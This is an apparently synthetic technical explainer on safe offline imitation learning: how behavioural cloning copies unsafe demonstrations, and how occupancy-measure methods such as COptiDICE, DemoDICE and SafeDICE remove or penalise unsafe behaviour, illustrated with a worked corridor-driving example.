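# Safe imitation learning from demonstrations that contain unsafe behaviour: constrained occupancy matching and SafeDICE

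## Why imitation copies unsafe behaviour, and how occupancy measures describe it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of people or other programs doing it. It suits tasks like driving, where good performance is easier to record than to define. Most methods assume that the recordings are worth copying. Safe imitation learning deals with recordings that include unsafe behaviour, such as a large collection of driving logs in which most drivers stopped at red lights and some did not, without labels showing which logs are which.

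Some demonstrations usually do have labels, and these tend to be the unsafe ones. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of unsafe behaviour that people already collect separately, black-box data from car crashes and chatbot replies that users report as toxic. Labelling a whole demonstration is also easier than scoring the danger of every step in it, as *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) points out. In surgical robotics, for example, it is hard to say what score a single movement should get. The learner therefore receives a small set of unsafe demonstrations, each labelled as a whole, and a large unlabelled set that mixes unsafe behaviour with preferred behaviour, which does the task well and respects the safety constraint.

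Task performance does not separate the preferred runs from the unsafe ones in the large set. In the simulated walking task that Jang and colleagues used, both kinds of run earned an average reward of 940, but the average safety cost was 56 for preferred runs and 378 for unsafe ones. The simulated walker performed just as well in the unsafe runs, but its joints moved faster than the constraint allowed.

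The learner also works offline, using only the fixed recordings. It runs no trials of its own, because testing a half-trained driving policy on a road would risk the unsafe behaviour that the method is meant to avoid.

### Cloning a mixed dataset

Researchers usually model such tasks as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution p₀ over starting states, and transition probabilities T(s′|s,a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each step also has a reward, but an imitation learner isn't given it. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives step t a weight of γᵗ, so later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, the value Jang and colleagues used, step 100 counts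 for a little over a third as much as the first.

In a simple example, each car trip has two steps. The car drives down a corridor to a junction, then makes either a safe turn or an unsafe one, after which a new trip begins. The preferred driver always makes the safe turn, while the unsafe driver always makes the unsafe one, but both behave the same way in the corridor. The unsafe driver made 40 per cent of the unlabelled trips.

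The simplest imitation method is behavioural cloning, which treats the recordings as examples for supervised learning. Given N recorded pairs of state and action, it picks the policy that minimises

−(1/N) Σₖ log π(aₖ|sₖ),

so training raises the probability of whatever action the recording shows in each state. When the states are few enough to list, the answer comes down to counting. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives it explicitly: in a state that the recordings visit, the cloned policy takes each action as often as the recordings do, and in a state they never visit it picks uniformly at random. At the junction, then, the clone makes the unsafe turn 40 per cent of the time.

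The loss does not distinguish the bad 40 per cent from the rest, and more data of the same kind only brings the estimate closer to 0.4. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) gives an extreme example. In every state, one action earns a reward and the other earns nothing. The expert always takes the rewarded action, and a second policy always takes the other. Cloning the pooled data produces the mixture of the two policies, so if each supplied half of the data, the clone earns about half as much as the expert.

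The same thing happens in less artificial settings. Jang and colleagues built a gridworld of six rooms in which the preferred route to the goal leads right and the unsafe one leads down, and the cloned policy followed both. When they cloned the unlabelled data in five simulated control tasks, between 22 and 49 per cent of the resulting runs broke the cost limit. (Imitation is not to blame for all of that. In the cart-and-pole task, some starting positions make a violation unavoidable.)

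A clone can even have a higher share of unsafe trips than its data. Suppose each trip has five such junctions, the unsafe driver turns unsafely at all five, and the state does not indicate who is driving. Then 40 per cent of the recorded trips contain an unsafe turn. The clone has a separate 40 per cent chance of turning unsafely at each junction, so only 0.6⁵ of its trips, about 8 per cent, are safe throughout.

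### Counting visits

A policy's choice in one state affects which states come next, so action probabilities taken one state at a time do not show how often the car ends up doing something unsafe. The occupancy measure does. It is the normalised, discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with t running from 0 to infinity.

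The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to one. Many papers call this object the stationary distribution. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it concretely as how often each pair turns up in runs that end with probability 1 − γ after every step.

The formula breaks down at γ = 1, where *OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) uses the long-run share of steps instead. That version gives the roundest numbers for the corridor, where the car spends exactly half its steps. With γ = 0.99 the corridor's share would be 0.5025, so the choice makes little difference. d_P, d_N and d_U denote the occupancy measures of preferred behaviour, the unsafe demonstrations and the unlabelled demonstrations, respectively.

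| | Corridor | Safe turn | Unsafe turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, d_P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe, d_N | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unlabelled, d_U | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The bottom row is a weighted average of the two above it:

d_U = (1 − α) d_P + α d_N,

where α is the unsafe share, here 0.4. Jang and colleagues assume that real data have this form, with α unknown. It is a simplification. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, object that recorded trips typically span a whole range of safety costs and do not fall neatly into two kinds. The formula also takes the flagged recordings to be typical of the unsafe runs hidden in the large set, and one can doubt that for crash data, since most reckless drives do not end in a crash.

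Not every set of numbers that adds up to one is an occupancy measure. Take (0.2, 0.8, 0). A car with that record would be turning at the junction four times as often as it drove up to it. The flow constraint rules such cases out. For every state s,

Σₐ d(s,a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ T(s|s̄,ā) d(s̄,ā),

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s̄,ā) from which the car might have come. The left side is the traffic leaving s. The right side is the traffic entering it, either at the start of a run or from an earlier step. In the corridor example with γ = 1 the constraint reduces to one requirement, that the two turns together get as much weight as the corridor. All three rows of the table pass.

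Any d that satisfies these equations, with no negative entries, belongs to some policy, and one can read that policy off directly:

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σₐ d(s,a).

For d_U, the probability of the unsafe turn is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, the same as cloning gave. Syed and colleagues proved in 2008 that this policy is the only one with occupancy measure d, and Ho and Ermon rely on their theorem in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). The one exception is when d gives a state no weight. The formula then divides zero by zero, and the policy may do anything in that state. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) deals with this case explicitly.

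The agreement with behavioural cloning holds generally. The flow equations are linear, so a weighted average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid, and d_U is therefore the occupancy measure of a single policy. The formula that recovers this policy from d_U, when applied to the data, is the same counting rule that behavioural cloning uses. With enough recordings, the clone therefore visits each state-action pair as often as the mixture does. In states that only unsafe drivers reach, such as the wrong side of the road after a bad turn, the clone has only unsafe drivers to copy.

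Expected cost is also linear in d. If each unsafe turn has a cost of 1, the average cost per step is Σ d(s,a) c(s,a), which is 0 for preferred behaviour, 0.5 for the unsafe driver and 0.2 for the mixture. A limit on expected cost is therefore a linear condition on d, which is much of the reason for working with visits. But d records only averages. In the five-junction example, the clone and its data have identical occupancy measures, with an average of two unsafe turns per trip, although 92 per cent of the clone's trips contain an unsafe turn, compared with 40 per cent of the recorded trips.

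### Matching visits to a target

Comparing two occupancy measures takes a notion of distance, and two of them come up constantly in this literature. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s,a) ln [p(s,a)/q(s,a)].

The KL divergence D_KL(p‖q) is zero only when p and q agree everywhere. When we compare preferred behaviour with the unlabelled data, the corridor contributes nothing because both distributions give it 0.5. The safe turn contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3), so D_KL(d_P‖d_U) ≈ 0.26. The reverse divergence, D_KL(d_U‖d_P), is infinite because d_U gives weight to the unsafe turn and d_P gives it none.

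Total variation distance is symmetric and never exceeds one. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D_TV(p,q) = ½ Σ |p(s,a) − q(s,a)|.

The total variation distance between d_P and d_U is ½(0 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. For any two distributions p and q, this distance is the largest difference in how often any chosen group of steps occurs. If a policy is within 0.2 of preferred behaviour, at most a fifth of its steps are ones that preferred behaviour never takes.

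Imitation then means finding the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's, usually by minimising D_KL(d^π‖d_P). Inverse reinforcement learning, an older and less direct approach, first infers a cost function that explains the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy to minimise that cost. Ho and Ermon showed that if nothing restricts the choice of cost function, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. They also warned against exact matching when data is limited, because most state-action pairs in a large environment never appear in the recordings and an exactly matched policy would never visit them.

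The usual argument for matching visits instead of cloning is that a cloned policy drifts away from the recorded states. A small mistake can take it to a state that no recording covers, and Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) note in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* that it has had no way to learn how to recover from there. Ho and Ermon describe the result as compounding error. An objective defined on visits penalises reaching the wrong states directly, whereas the cloning loss depends only on actions in recorded states.

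Occupancy matching still copies unsafe behaviour if the target is d_U, the distribution of the mixed dataset. The best possible score, zero, then goes to the policy that makes the unsafe turn 40 per cent of the time. A policy that always turned safely would score 0.26, the KL figure above, and training would push it back towards the mixture. With d_P as the target, any nonzero probability of making the unsafe turn makes the divergence infinite. But the learner is not given d_P, so SafeDICE keeps the matching objective and builds the missing target by subtracting the unsafe share of the visits from d_U.

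### Ordinary steps in unsafe recordings

Not everything in the flagged recordings should be treated as behaviour to avoid, because half the steps in the unsafe recordings are corridor driving, identical to what the preferred driver does. Deleting from the unlabelled data every pair that also occurs in an unsafe recording would leave only the safe turn. The remaining target, (0, 1, 0), describes a car that turns at a junction it never drives up to, which violates the flow constraint. Penalising pairs in proportion to d_N would penalise the corridor as much as the unsafe turn, because d_N gives each a weight of 0.5.

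The two-step example is an extreme case, but longer recordings usually make the problem worse. If a hundred-step drive goes wrong at one turn, the unsafe label is wrong for the other ninety-nine steps. Burnwal and colleagues encountered this problem in *SafeMIL* when they cut unsafe runs into short segments for training, because some segments labelled unsafe showed preferred behaviour. They compare averages over many segments to reduce the effect of the mislabelled ones. Jang and colleagues deliberately gave the two policies in their six-room gridworld some stretches of shared behaviour, because they judged this set-up more natural.

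Comparing the two datasets singles out the unsafe turn, which makes up 0.5 of the visits in the unsafe demonstrations and 0.2 in the unlabelled ones, a ratio of 2.5. The ratio is 1 for the corridor and 0 for the safe turn. The ratio of two occupancy measures at a given pair is called a density ratio, and most methods that use unsafe demonstrations well depend on estimating one in some form.

Even a perfect ratio can only separate behaviours that the recorded data distinguishes. The reckless driver may have come down the corridor at twice the speed limit. If the recorded state includes speed, the fast and slow approaches are different state-action pairs, and the ratio separates them. Without speed, they are the same pair, and no calculation on state-action pairs can tell them apart.

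### Where DICE came from

Density ratios between occupancy measures were studied before anyone applied them to unsafe demonstrations. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name DICE, for distribution correction estimation. It estimates how well a new policy would perform, using logs that other policies produced. If the ratio w(s,a) of the new policy's occupancy measure to that of the data is known, the new policy's performance is the average of the logged rewards weighted by w. In the corridor example, with the unlabelled trips as the log and the preferred driver as the new policy, the weights are 1 for the corridor, 1.67 for the safe turn and 0 for the unsafe one.

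Nachum and colleagues used a change of variables to compute w without samples from the new policy, which are unavailable offline. They wrote the unknown function as the difference between a second function at one step and its discounted expected value at the next. Summed over a whole run, these differences cancel in sequence and leave only a term for the starting states, which can be drawn from a log. Unlike earlier methods, theirs also works without knowing the policy that produced the data, which matters for logs from many unidentified drivers.

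Later the same year, Kostrikov and colleagues applied the substitution to imitation. Their algorithm, ValueDICE, minimises the KL divergence between the learner's visits and the expert's without needing fresh runs from the learner. However, it requires a nested optimisation, maximising over policies while minimising over the auxiliary function. Jang and colleagues suggest that this nesting, along with evaluating actions that the data do not contain, may cause numerical instability when all the data are fixed in advance.

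OptiDICE (Lee and colleagues, 2021) avoids both. It solves directly for the best occupancy measure, subject to the flow constraint and a penalty for straying from the data, and extracts a policy only at the end. This reduces the nested problem to a single convex minimisation. OptiDICE still needs rewards in the data, as does its successor *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which adds limits on cost. SafeDICE uses the same machinery but replaces the rewards with information from the flagged recordings. Later methods in the family include *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *DexDICE* (2026). In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues collect safe demonstrations and high-performing ones separately, because pooling them leaves the learner to disentangle safety from performance afterwards.

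## Matching the formulation to the labels available

Flagged crash recordings are only one kind of label. A team might instead have a sensor reading for every step, or a set of trips by trusted instructors. Each kind of label supports a different optimisation problem. All five problems in the table optimise over occupancy measures d that satisfy the flow constraint.

| Labels available | Formulation | Main expense |
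|---|---|---|
| A reward and a cost for every step | Maximise reward while keeping expected cost under a limit | Writing a cost function that is right in every situation |
| Good examples, plus unlabelled data | Match the good examples while staying close to the unlabelled data | Finding demonstrators who are both skilled and safe |
| Unsafe examples, plus unlabelled data | Subtract the unsafe visits and match the rest, or learn a cost from the unsafe examples | Little, where incidents are already on file |
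| Good and bad examples, plus unlabelled data | Match the good examples while moving away from the bad | Collecting both kinds of label |
| Cautious examples, plus fast but risky ones | Match the fast examples using only actions found in the cautious ones | Collecting two sets of demonstrations, each with one aim |

### When every step has a cost

Some violations are easy to record. If a robot logs the speed of its joints, a program can charge a cost of 1 for every step that exceeds the speed limit. The standard model for such data is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which is a Markov decision process with a cost c(s,a) for each step and a limit b on the expected cost. The task is to find the d that maximises

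Σ d(s,a) r(s,a), subject to Σ d(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ b and the flow constraint,

where r(s,a) is the reward. The objective and both constraints are linear in d, so standard software can solve the problem if the states are few enough to list and the transition probabilities are known.

Suppose the unsafe turn in the corridor example is a shortcut with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while the safe turn has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. If the unsafe turn has weight u in the occupancy measure, the safe turn has weight 0.5 − u, the average reward is 0.5 + u and the average cost is u. If the average cost is limited to 0.1, the best policy has u = 0.1, so it makes the unsafe turn on one trip in five.

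Some recent work uses stricter standards for this reason. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the cost limit to zero. Costs are never negative, so only a policy that never incurs a cost can meet this limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) evaluates safety state by state instead of on average. Neither standard can be met when some starting positions make a violation unavoidable, as in the cart-and-pole task.

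The usual way to handle the limit is to replace it with a penalty. Each unit of cost is penalised by a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which leaves an ordinary reward problem with r − λc in place of r. In the corridor example, the unsafe turn is then worth 2 − λ and the safe turn 1. The best policy always takes the unsafe turn when λ is below 1 and the safe turn when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 the two turns are worth the same, and the limit determines how often the policy should take each. An algorithm can find the right λ by raising it when the estimated cost is over the limit and lowering it when the estimated cost is under the limit.

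### How COptiDICE solves the problem offline

Lee and colleagues designed COptiDICE to solve this problem from recordings alone. Like OptiDICE, it penalises straying from the data, by subtracting βD(d‖d_D) from the reward, where d_D is the occupancy measure of the data, D is a divergence such as KL, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (Most papers write this weight as α, which here stands for the unsafe share.)

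The penalty pulls the policy towards whatever behaviour the data contain. With a KL penalty, β = 1 and the unlabelled trips from the corridor table as the data, the multiplier that brings u down to 0.1 is 1.98 instead of 1, because 40 per cent of the recorded trips include the unsafe turn and the multiplier has to offset that pull.

Two things are missing offline: the transition probabilities and samples from the new policy. COptiDICE first gives the flow constraint a multiplier of its own, ν(s), for each state. This works like an estimate of how valuable it is to be in that state. The terms for each state-action pair then combine into

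e(s,a) = r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γE[ν(s′)] − ν(s),

which measures how much better an action is than the state's estimated value, after paying for cost. Next, the algorithm replaces d with w·d_D, where w is the density ratio d/d_D, so that it can average over recorded steps as DualDICE does. The recorded next state stands in for the transition probabilities.

For any ν and λ, the best w has an explicit formula. With the KL divergence it is w = exp(e/β − 1), so recorded steps with a high e get more weight. Substituting this formula leaves a single convex minimisation, as in OptiDICE, but over λ as well as ν. The more common actor-critic approach trains a policy, a value estimate and a Lagrange multiplier at the same time. Each depends on the other two, which can make training unstable. COptiDICE extracts its policy after the minimisation, using weighted behavioural cloning when the problem is too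 large for a table.

The same weights also give an estimate of the new policy's cost, the average of w·c over the data. Lee and colleagues found that holding this estimate under the limit did not keep the true cost under it. Errors in estimated reward often do little harm, because the algorithm mainly needs to rank actions correctly, but the cost estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit. Optimisation makes this worse by favouring policies whose cost happens to be underestimated.

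COptiDICE therefore constrains an upper estimate of the cost. It searches for the reweighting of the recorded steps that gives the highest cost estimate, while keeping the reweighted data within a KL divergence ε of the original and consistent with the flow constraint. Setting ε = 0 gives the plain estimate, and a larger ε gives a more cautious policy.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on 10,000 randomly generated CMDPs with a cost limit of 0.1. When the policy that collected the data had a cost of 0.11, behavioural cloning, two other baselines and COptiDICE with the plain estimate produced policies that exceeded the limit. COptiDICE with the upper estimate generally met the limit, though it gave up some reward when there were very few recordings.

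### Guarantees and data coverage

Lee and colleagues did not prove how much data their method needs. Later papers prove results of this kind, which depend on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the steps a policy would take. Many earlier guarantees required the data to cover every possible policy. In *Safe and Efficient*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) object that for safety problems this would mean recording every dangerous action in every dangerous state.

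*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) explains where the requirement comes from. To adjust the weight on cost, an algorithm has to estimate the cost of each policy it produces during training, and some of those policies may reach situations that the recorded data doesn't cover. Working with occupancy measures avoids this problem.

Both papers require the data to cover only one optimal policy. The ratio of that policy's occupancy measure to that of the data must stay below some constant C everywhere. For a driver who always turns safely, the largest ratio in the corridor example is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. If only 1 per cent of the recorded trips made the safe turn, the largest ratio would be 100. The error bound of Ko and colleagues grows in proportion to C and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so guaranteeing the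 same error would then require 3,600 times as much data.

With n samples, Zhang and colleagues' method comes within an error proportional to 1/((1 − γ)√n) of both the best achievable return and the cost limit. Previous bounds had (1 − γ)² in the denominator, which makes them 100 times larger at γ = 0.99. In both papers, the policy may exceed the limit by the size of the error, so anyone who needs the limit to hold exactly would have to train with a lower one. Ko and colleagues also assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit and that the algorithm's function class can represent the value of every candidate policy. They acknowledge that the second assumption is strong.

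*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that DICE methods for constrained problems have not performed strongly in safe offline benchmarks. Ko and colleagues' algorithm was the only one in their comparison to stay under the cost limit on all eight simulated control tasks, but it earned an average normalised reward of just 0.30. Cloning only the recordings that met the limit earned 0.52, with an average cost of 0.82 times the limit. Anyone with cost labels can try that baseline first.

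One popular way of stabilising DICE training makes the cost estimate invalid. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to leaving out part of the gradient, after which the solution no longer satisfies the flow constraint. The learned weights then compare action probabilities within each state and ignore how often the policy reaches that state. Suppose half the recorded trips cross an icy road where every step has a cost, and the new policy never goes there. The weights on the icy road still average one, so the estimate includes the cost of a road that the new policy avoids. The proposed repair, CORSDICE, estimates the missing ratio of state visits separately and multiplies the weights by it.

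### Good examples and unlabelled data

Without rewards or costs, good examples can define the target. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *DemoDICE*, combine a small set of expert demonstrations with a large unlabelled set. If the experts show preferred behaviour, their method minimises

D_KL(d‖d_P) + β D_KL(d‖d_U),

subject to the flow constraint. The second term keeps the policy close to the much broader unlabelled data, because the expert recordings alone usually cover too few states to stop it from drifting.

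This is the COptiDICE problem without the cost limit. Up to a change of sign, the objective equals

Σ d(s,a) ln[d_P(s,a)/d_U(s,a)] − (1 + β) D_KL(d‖d_U).

The log of the density ratio serves as the reward, as *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) also notes. In the corridor example, this reward is 0 for the corridor, 0.51 for the safe turn and minus infinity for the unsafe one. In practice, the ratio comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the expert data from the unlabelled data.

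The minus infinity arises only if the experts never turn unsafely. Suppose 5 per cent of the expert trips include the unsafe turn. The odds of an unsafe turn are then 5 to 95 in the expert data and 40 to 60 in the unlabelled data. With β = 1, the best policy's odds are the geometric mean of the two, so it makes the unsafe turn on about 16 per cent of trips, three times the experts' rate. Lowering β to 0.05 reduces this to 5.6 per cent, but no choice of β gets below 5 per cent in this example. DemoDICE therefore needs expert data free of unsafe behaviour, and Jang and colleagues give this requirement as a reason for starting from unsafe examples instead.

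In *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out that, even when the experts are clean, the second term penalises the optimal policy whenever that policy differs from the unlabelled data. A smaller β reduces this bias but makes it easier for the policy to stray outside the data. Their method, RelaxDICE, applies little or no penalty until the ratio d/d_U passes a chosen bound. In the corridor example, a bound of 1.67 would leave the preferred driver unpenalised. In 22 settings with very poor unlabelled data, RelaxDICE beat the best earlier method by more than 30 per cent on average. ReDICE, introduced in *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* (2026), changes the objective to use a mixture of expert and imperfect data that preserves the original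 goal of matching the expert.

Good examples can also be combined with a cost limit. Zhang and colleagues deleted a quarter of the states from an expert's demonstrations in a maze, then trained a policy to minimise the KL divergence from the expert. The policy filled in the missing stretches. When they gave the top-right corner a cost and set the limit to zero, the policy kept out of that corner even though the expert's route went through it.

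### What the other labels identify

Unsafe examples are often the easiest labelled data to collect. Together with the unlabelled data, they identify the density ratio d_N/d_U but not the unsafe share α. The corridor data fit an unsafe share of 0.4 if preferred drivers always turn safely, and fit a share of 0.2 equally well if preferred drivers turn unsafely a quarter of the time. SafeDICE subtracts the unsafe visits, so it needs a further assumption to choose α.

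These labels also don't show which recordings perform the task well. Burnwal and colleagues assume that all the unlabelled recordings do, both in deriving OSIL's objective and in choosing its data. OSIL and SafeMIL use unsafe examples to learn a cost, which turns the problem back into one with a cost limit. An alternative is to train a model to rank every unlabelled trip above every flagged one, but Burnwal and colleagues and Jang and colleagues both note that this also ranks the unsafe trips hidden among the unlabelled ones above the flagged ones.

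Adding good examples determines the unsafe share α of the unlabelled data, provided that both labelled sets are representative. In the corridor example, the safe turn makes up 0.5 of the visits in the good examples, 0 in the bad ones and 0.3 in the unlabelled data, so 0.3 = (1 − α) × 0.5 and α = 0.4. If different state-action pairs gave different values of α, the data would not be a simple mixture of the two behaviours. ContraDICE, the method in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025), uses both sets of examples in an objective that remains convex. The drawback is the need to find clean experts, which methods that use only unsafe examples avoid.

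In the last row of the table, one expert demonstrates safety and another demonstrates performance. Seo and colleagues argue that demonstrations that are both safe and fast are often too expensive to collect from a single expert, whereas one driver can be cautious and another quick. The cautious recordings provide a set of actions demonstrated as safe, and the quick ones show what good performance looks like. DexDICE excludes any action missing from the cautious recordings, whether the action is dangerous or the cautious driver never needed it, so the two sets of recordings must overlap enough for some complete route to remain.

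### Four meanings of "constraint"

Papers in this area use "constraint" for four different things. One of them, the flow constraint, is unrelated to safety, since careful and reckless drivers both satisfy it fully.

A cost limit restricts only a policy's total cost, so with a limit of 0.1, the unsafe turn can have any weight up to 0.1. A support restriction rules out particular state-action pairs, so the unsafe turn must have weight zero. Seo and colleagues show that this restriction is equivalent to a cost limit of zero when every pair outside the permitted set has a positive cost.

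Removing unsafe mass changes the target but not which policies are allowed. The flow constraint is the only constraint in SafeDICE's optimisation, which has no cost limit or support restriction. Jang and colleagues call unsafe demonstrations constraint-violating because they exceed a cost limit, which the researchers use to label the data and test the result but never give to the learner.

The difference matters most when the requirements conflict. If a cost limit is too low for any policy to meet, or a support restriction leaves no complete route, the problem has no solution. If subtraction produces a target that no policy can match exactly, the optimisation looks for the closest valid occupancy measure, which may still include unsafe steps.

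## Removing unsafe visits from the imitation target

The unlabelled data is a weighted average of preferred and unsafe behaviour, d_U = (1 − α)d_P + αd_N. Anyone who knows α can rearrange this equation to get the preferred part:

d_P = (d_U − αd_N) / (1 − α).

The numerator subtracts the unsafe drivers' visits from the unlabelled data. Dividing by 1 − α scales the remainder up to sum to one again. SafeDICE uses the right-hand side as its imitation target. Jang and colleagues derive the method as if α were known and choose a value for it afterwards.

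In the corridor example α is 0.4, and the subtraction goes as follows.

| | Corridor | Safe turn | Unsafe turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled visits, d_U | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe drivers' visits, 0.4 × d_N | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Remainder | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Target (remainder ÷ 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Target ÷ d_U | 1 | 1.67 | 0 |

The target is exactly d_P. The subtraction needs no labels for individual steps. It removes only the visits that unsafe drivers contributed, so the corridor stays in the target even though corridor driving makes up half of every unsafe recording.

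### Rewriting the objective as an average over recordings

SafeDICE looks for the occupancy measure d that minimises

D_KL(d ‖ (d_U − αd_N)/(1 − α)), subject to the flow constraint.

(Jang and colleagues rejected the alternative of maximising the divergence from d_N, because KL divergence has no upper limit and the optimisation can run off to infinity.)

An offline learner has neither samples from d nor the transition probabilities, so it can't use this expression directly. As in COptiDICE, the derivation rewrites the expression as an average over recordings, here the unlabelled ones.

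It starts by attaching a multiplier ν(s) to the flow constraint for each state. Writing d_T for the target, the problem becomes to maximise over d, and minimise over ν, the quantity

−D_KL(d‖d_T) + Σₛ ν(s) [(1 − γ)p₀(s) + γ Σ T(s|s̄,ā)d(s̄,ā) − Σₐ d(s,a)].

The term in square brackets is the flow into state s minus the flow out of it. If the two differ in any state, some choice of ν(s) makes the whole expression arbitrarily low. The maximum over d must therefore be at an occupancy measure whose inflow and outflow are equal in every state.

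Next, collect the terms for each state-action pair. A visit to (s,a) counts once as traffic leaving s, which contributes −ν(s), and once as traffic entering the next state, which contributes γE[ν(s′)]. The quantity becomes

(1 − γ)E[ν(s₀)] + Σ d(s,a) {γE[ν(s′)] − ν(s) − ln[d(s,a)/d_T(s,a)]},

where s₀ is a starting state.

The unlabelled data comes in by splitting the logarithm: ln(d/d_T) = ln(d/d_U) − ln(d_T/d_U). The ratio d/d_U is the correction w(s,a), which measures how much more often the new policy visits a pair than the data does. The other logarithm is

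r_α(s,a) = ln [(d_U(s,a) − αd_N(s,a)) / ((1 − α)d_U(s,a))].

This term acts as a reward that is positive for pairs that preferred behaviour visits more often than the mixture does, and negative for pairs that it visits less often. When α is correct, r_α equals ln(d_P/d_U), the same reward that DemoDICE gets from clean expert recordings. Its value is 0 for the corridor, 0.51 for the safe turn and minus infinity for the unsafe one. SafeDICE omits DemoDICE's penalty for departing from the unlabelled data, so its ideal solution is d_P rather than a compromise between d_P and d_U.

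The reward and the multipliers then combine into

A_ν(s,a) = r_α(s,a) + γE[ν(s′)] − ν(s).

*Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* interprets the corresponding terms in DemoDICE as a pseudo-reward, a pseudo value function and an advantage, which is the usual name for a quantity like e in COptiDICE. An action with a high pseudo-reward r_α can still have a low advantage A_ν if it leads to states where the pseudo value ν is low.

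Since d = w·d_U, a sum weighted by d is an average over the unlabelled data weighted by w. The final form is

L(w,ν) = (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀)] + E_{d_U}[w(A_ν − ln w)].

The recordings contain the starting states, the state-action pairs and the next states. The only other quantity needed is r_α, which depends on the two datasets only through the density ratio d_N/d_U. A discriminator can estimate that ratio.

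### Solving for the weights

It's easier to maximise over w first and then minimise over ν. Jang and colleagues justify this order by the convexity of the problem. In *OLLIE*, Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024) carry out the same derivation with an expert's occupancy measure as the target. They state that swapping the order requires some valid occupancy measure to give every state-action pair a positive weight, which is true when every state is reachable.

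With ν fixed, the best w for one pair doesn't depend on the others. The derivative of w(A_ν − ln w) is A_ν − ln w − 1, which is zero when

w(s,a) = exp(A_ν(s,a) − 1).

This is the COptiDICE formula with β = 1 and no cost. At this value A_ν − ln w equals 1, so each recorded pair contributes just its weight to the average. What remains is to find the ν that minimises

(1 − γ)E[ν(s₀)] + E_{d_U}[exp(A_ν − 1)].

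The expression is convex because A_ν is linear in ν and the exponential of a linear function is convex. It contains no policy, so the learner never has to evaluate actions that are not in the recordings.

Lowering ν by one unit in every state reduces the first term by 1 − γ, but it also raises every A_ν by 1 − γ, which makes all the weights larger and increases the second term. These effects cancel when the weights average one over the data, which is equivalent to the new visits adding up to one. Adjusting ν in a single state balances the visits into and out of that state in the same way.

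When γ = 1, changing ν by the same amount everywhere has no effect, so the total weight is undetermined. Yue and colleagues handle this case by requiring the visits to sum to one. The corridor weights are 1, 1.67 and 0 with or without discounting.

The policy is trained by behavioural cloning on the unlabelled data, with each recorded state-action pair weighted in proportion to w. At the junction, the safe turn has a total weight of 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.5 and the unsafe turn has 0.2 × 0 = 0, so the cloned policy always takes the safe turn.

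### With exact ratios, SafeDICE is weighted cloning

Jang and colleagues don't discuss the case where r_α is exactly right. The following derivation is not theirs, but it uses only their equations.

Both d_U and d_N satisfy the flow constraint because each is the occupancy measure of some policy. The flow equations are linear, so subtracting αd_N from d_U and dividing by 1 − α gives a result that also satisfies them. The target is therefore a valid occupancy measure, and the smallest possible divergence from it is zero.

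Now set ν to the same value in every state, −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 when γ = 0.99. Then γE[ν(s′)] − ν(s) equals 1 everywhere, so A_ν = r_α + 1 and

w = exp(r_α) = d_P/d_U.

The first term of the objective is −1. The second is the average of d_P/d_U over the unlabelled data, which is 1, so the total is 0. No ν can give a lower value, because the target itself is always a candidate in the inner maximisation and scores exactly 0. A constant ν is therefore optimal, and the optimisation over ν has only rescaled the weights. In the corridor example, the objective is 0.37 at ν = 0 and falls to 0 at ν = −100.

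For a step drawn at random from the unlabelled data, the probability that a preferred driver produced it, given only its state and action, is (1 − α)d_P/d_U. This is 0.6 for the corridor, 1 for the safe turn and 0 for the unsafe one. SafeDICE's weight is this probability divided by 1 − α. Multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the cloned policy, so with exact ratios SafeDICE is equivalent to cloning each recorded action weighted by this probability.

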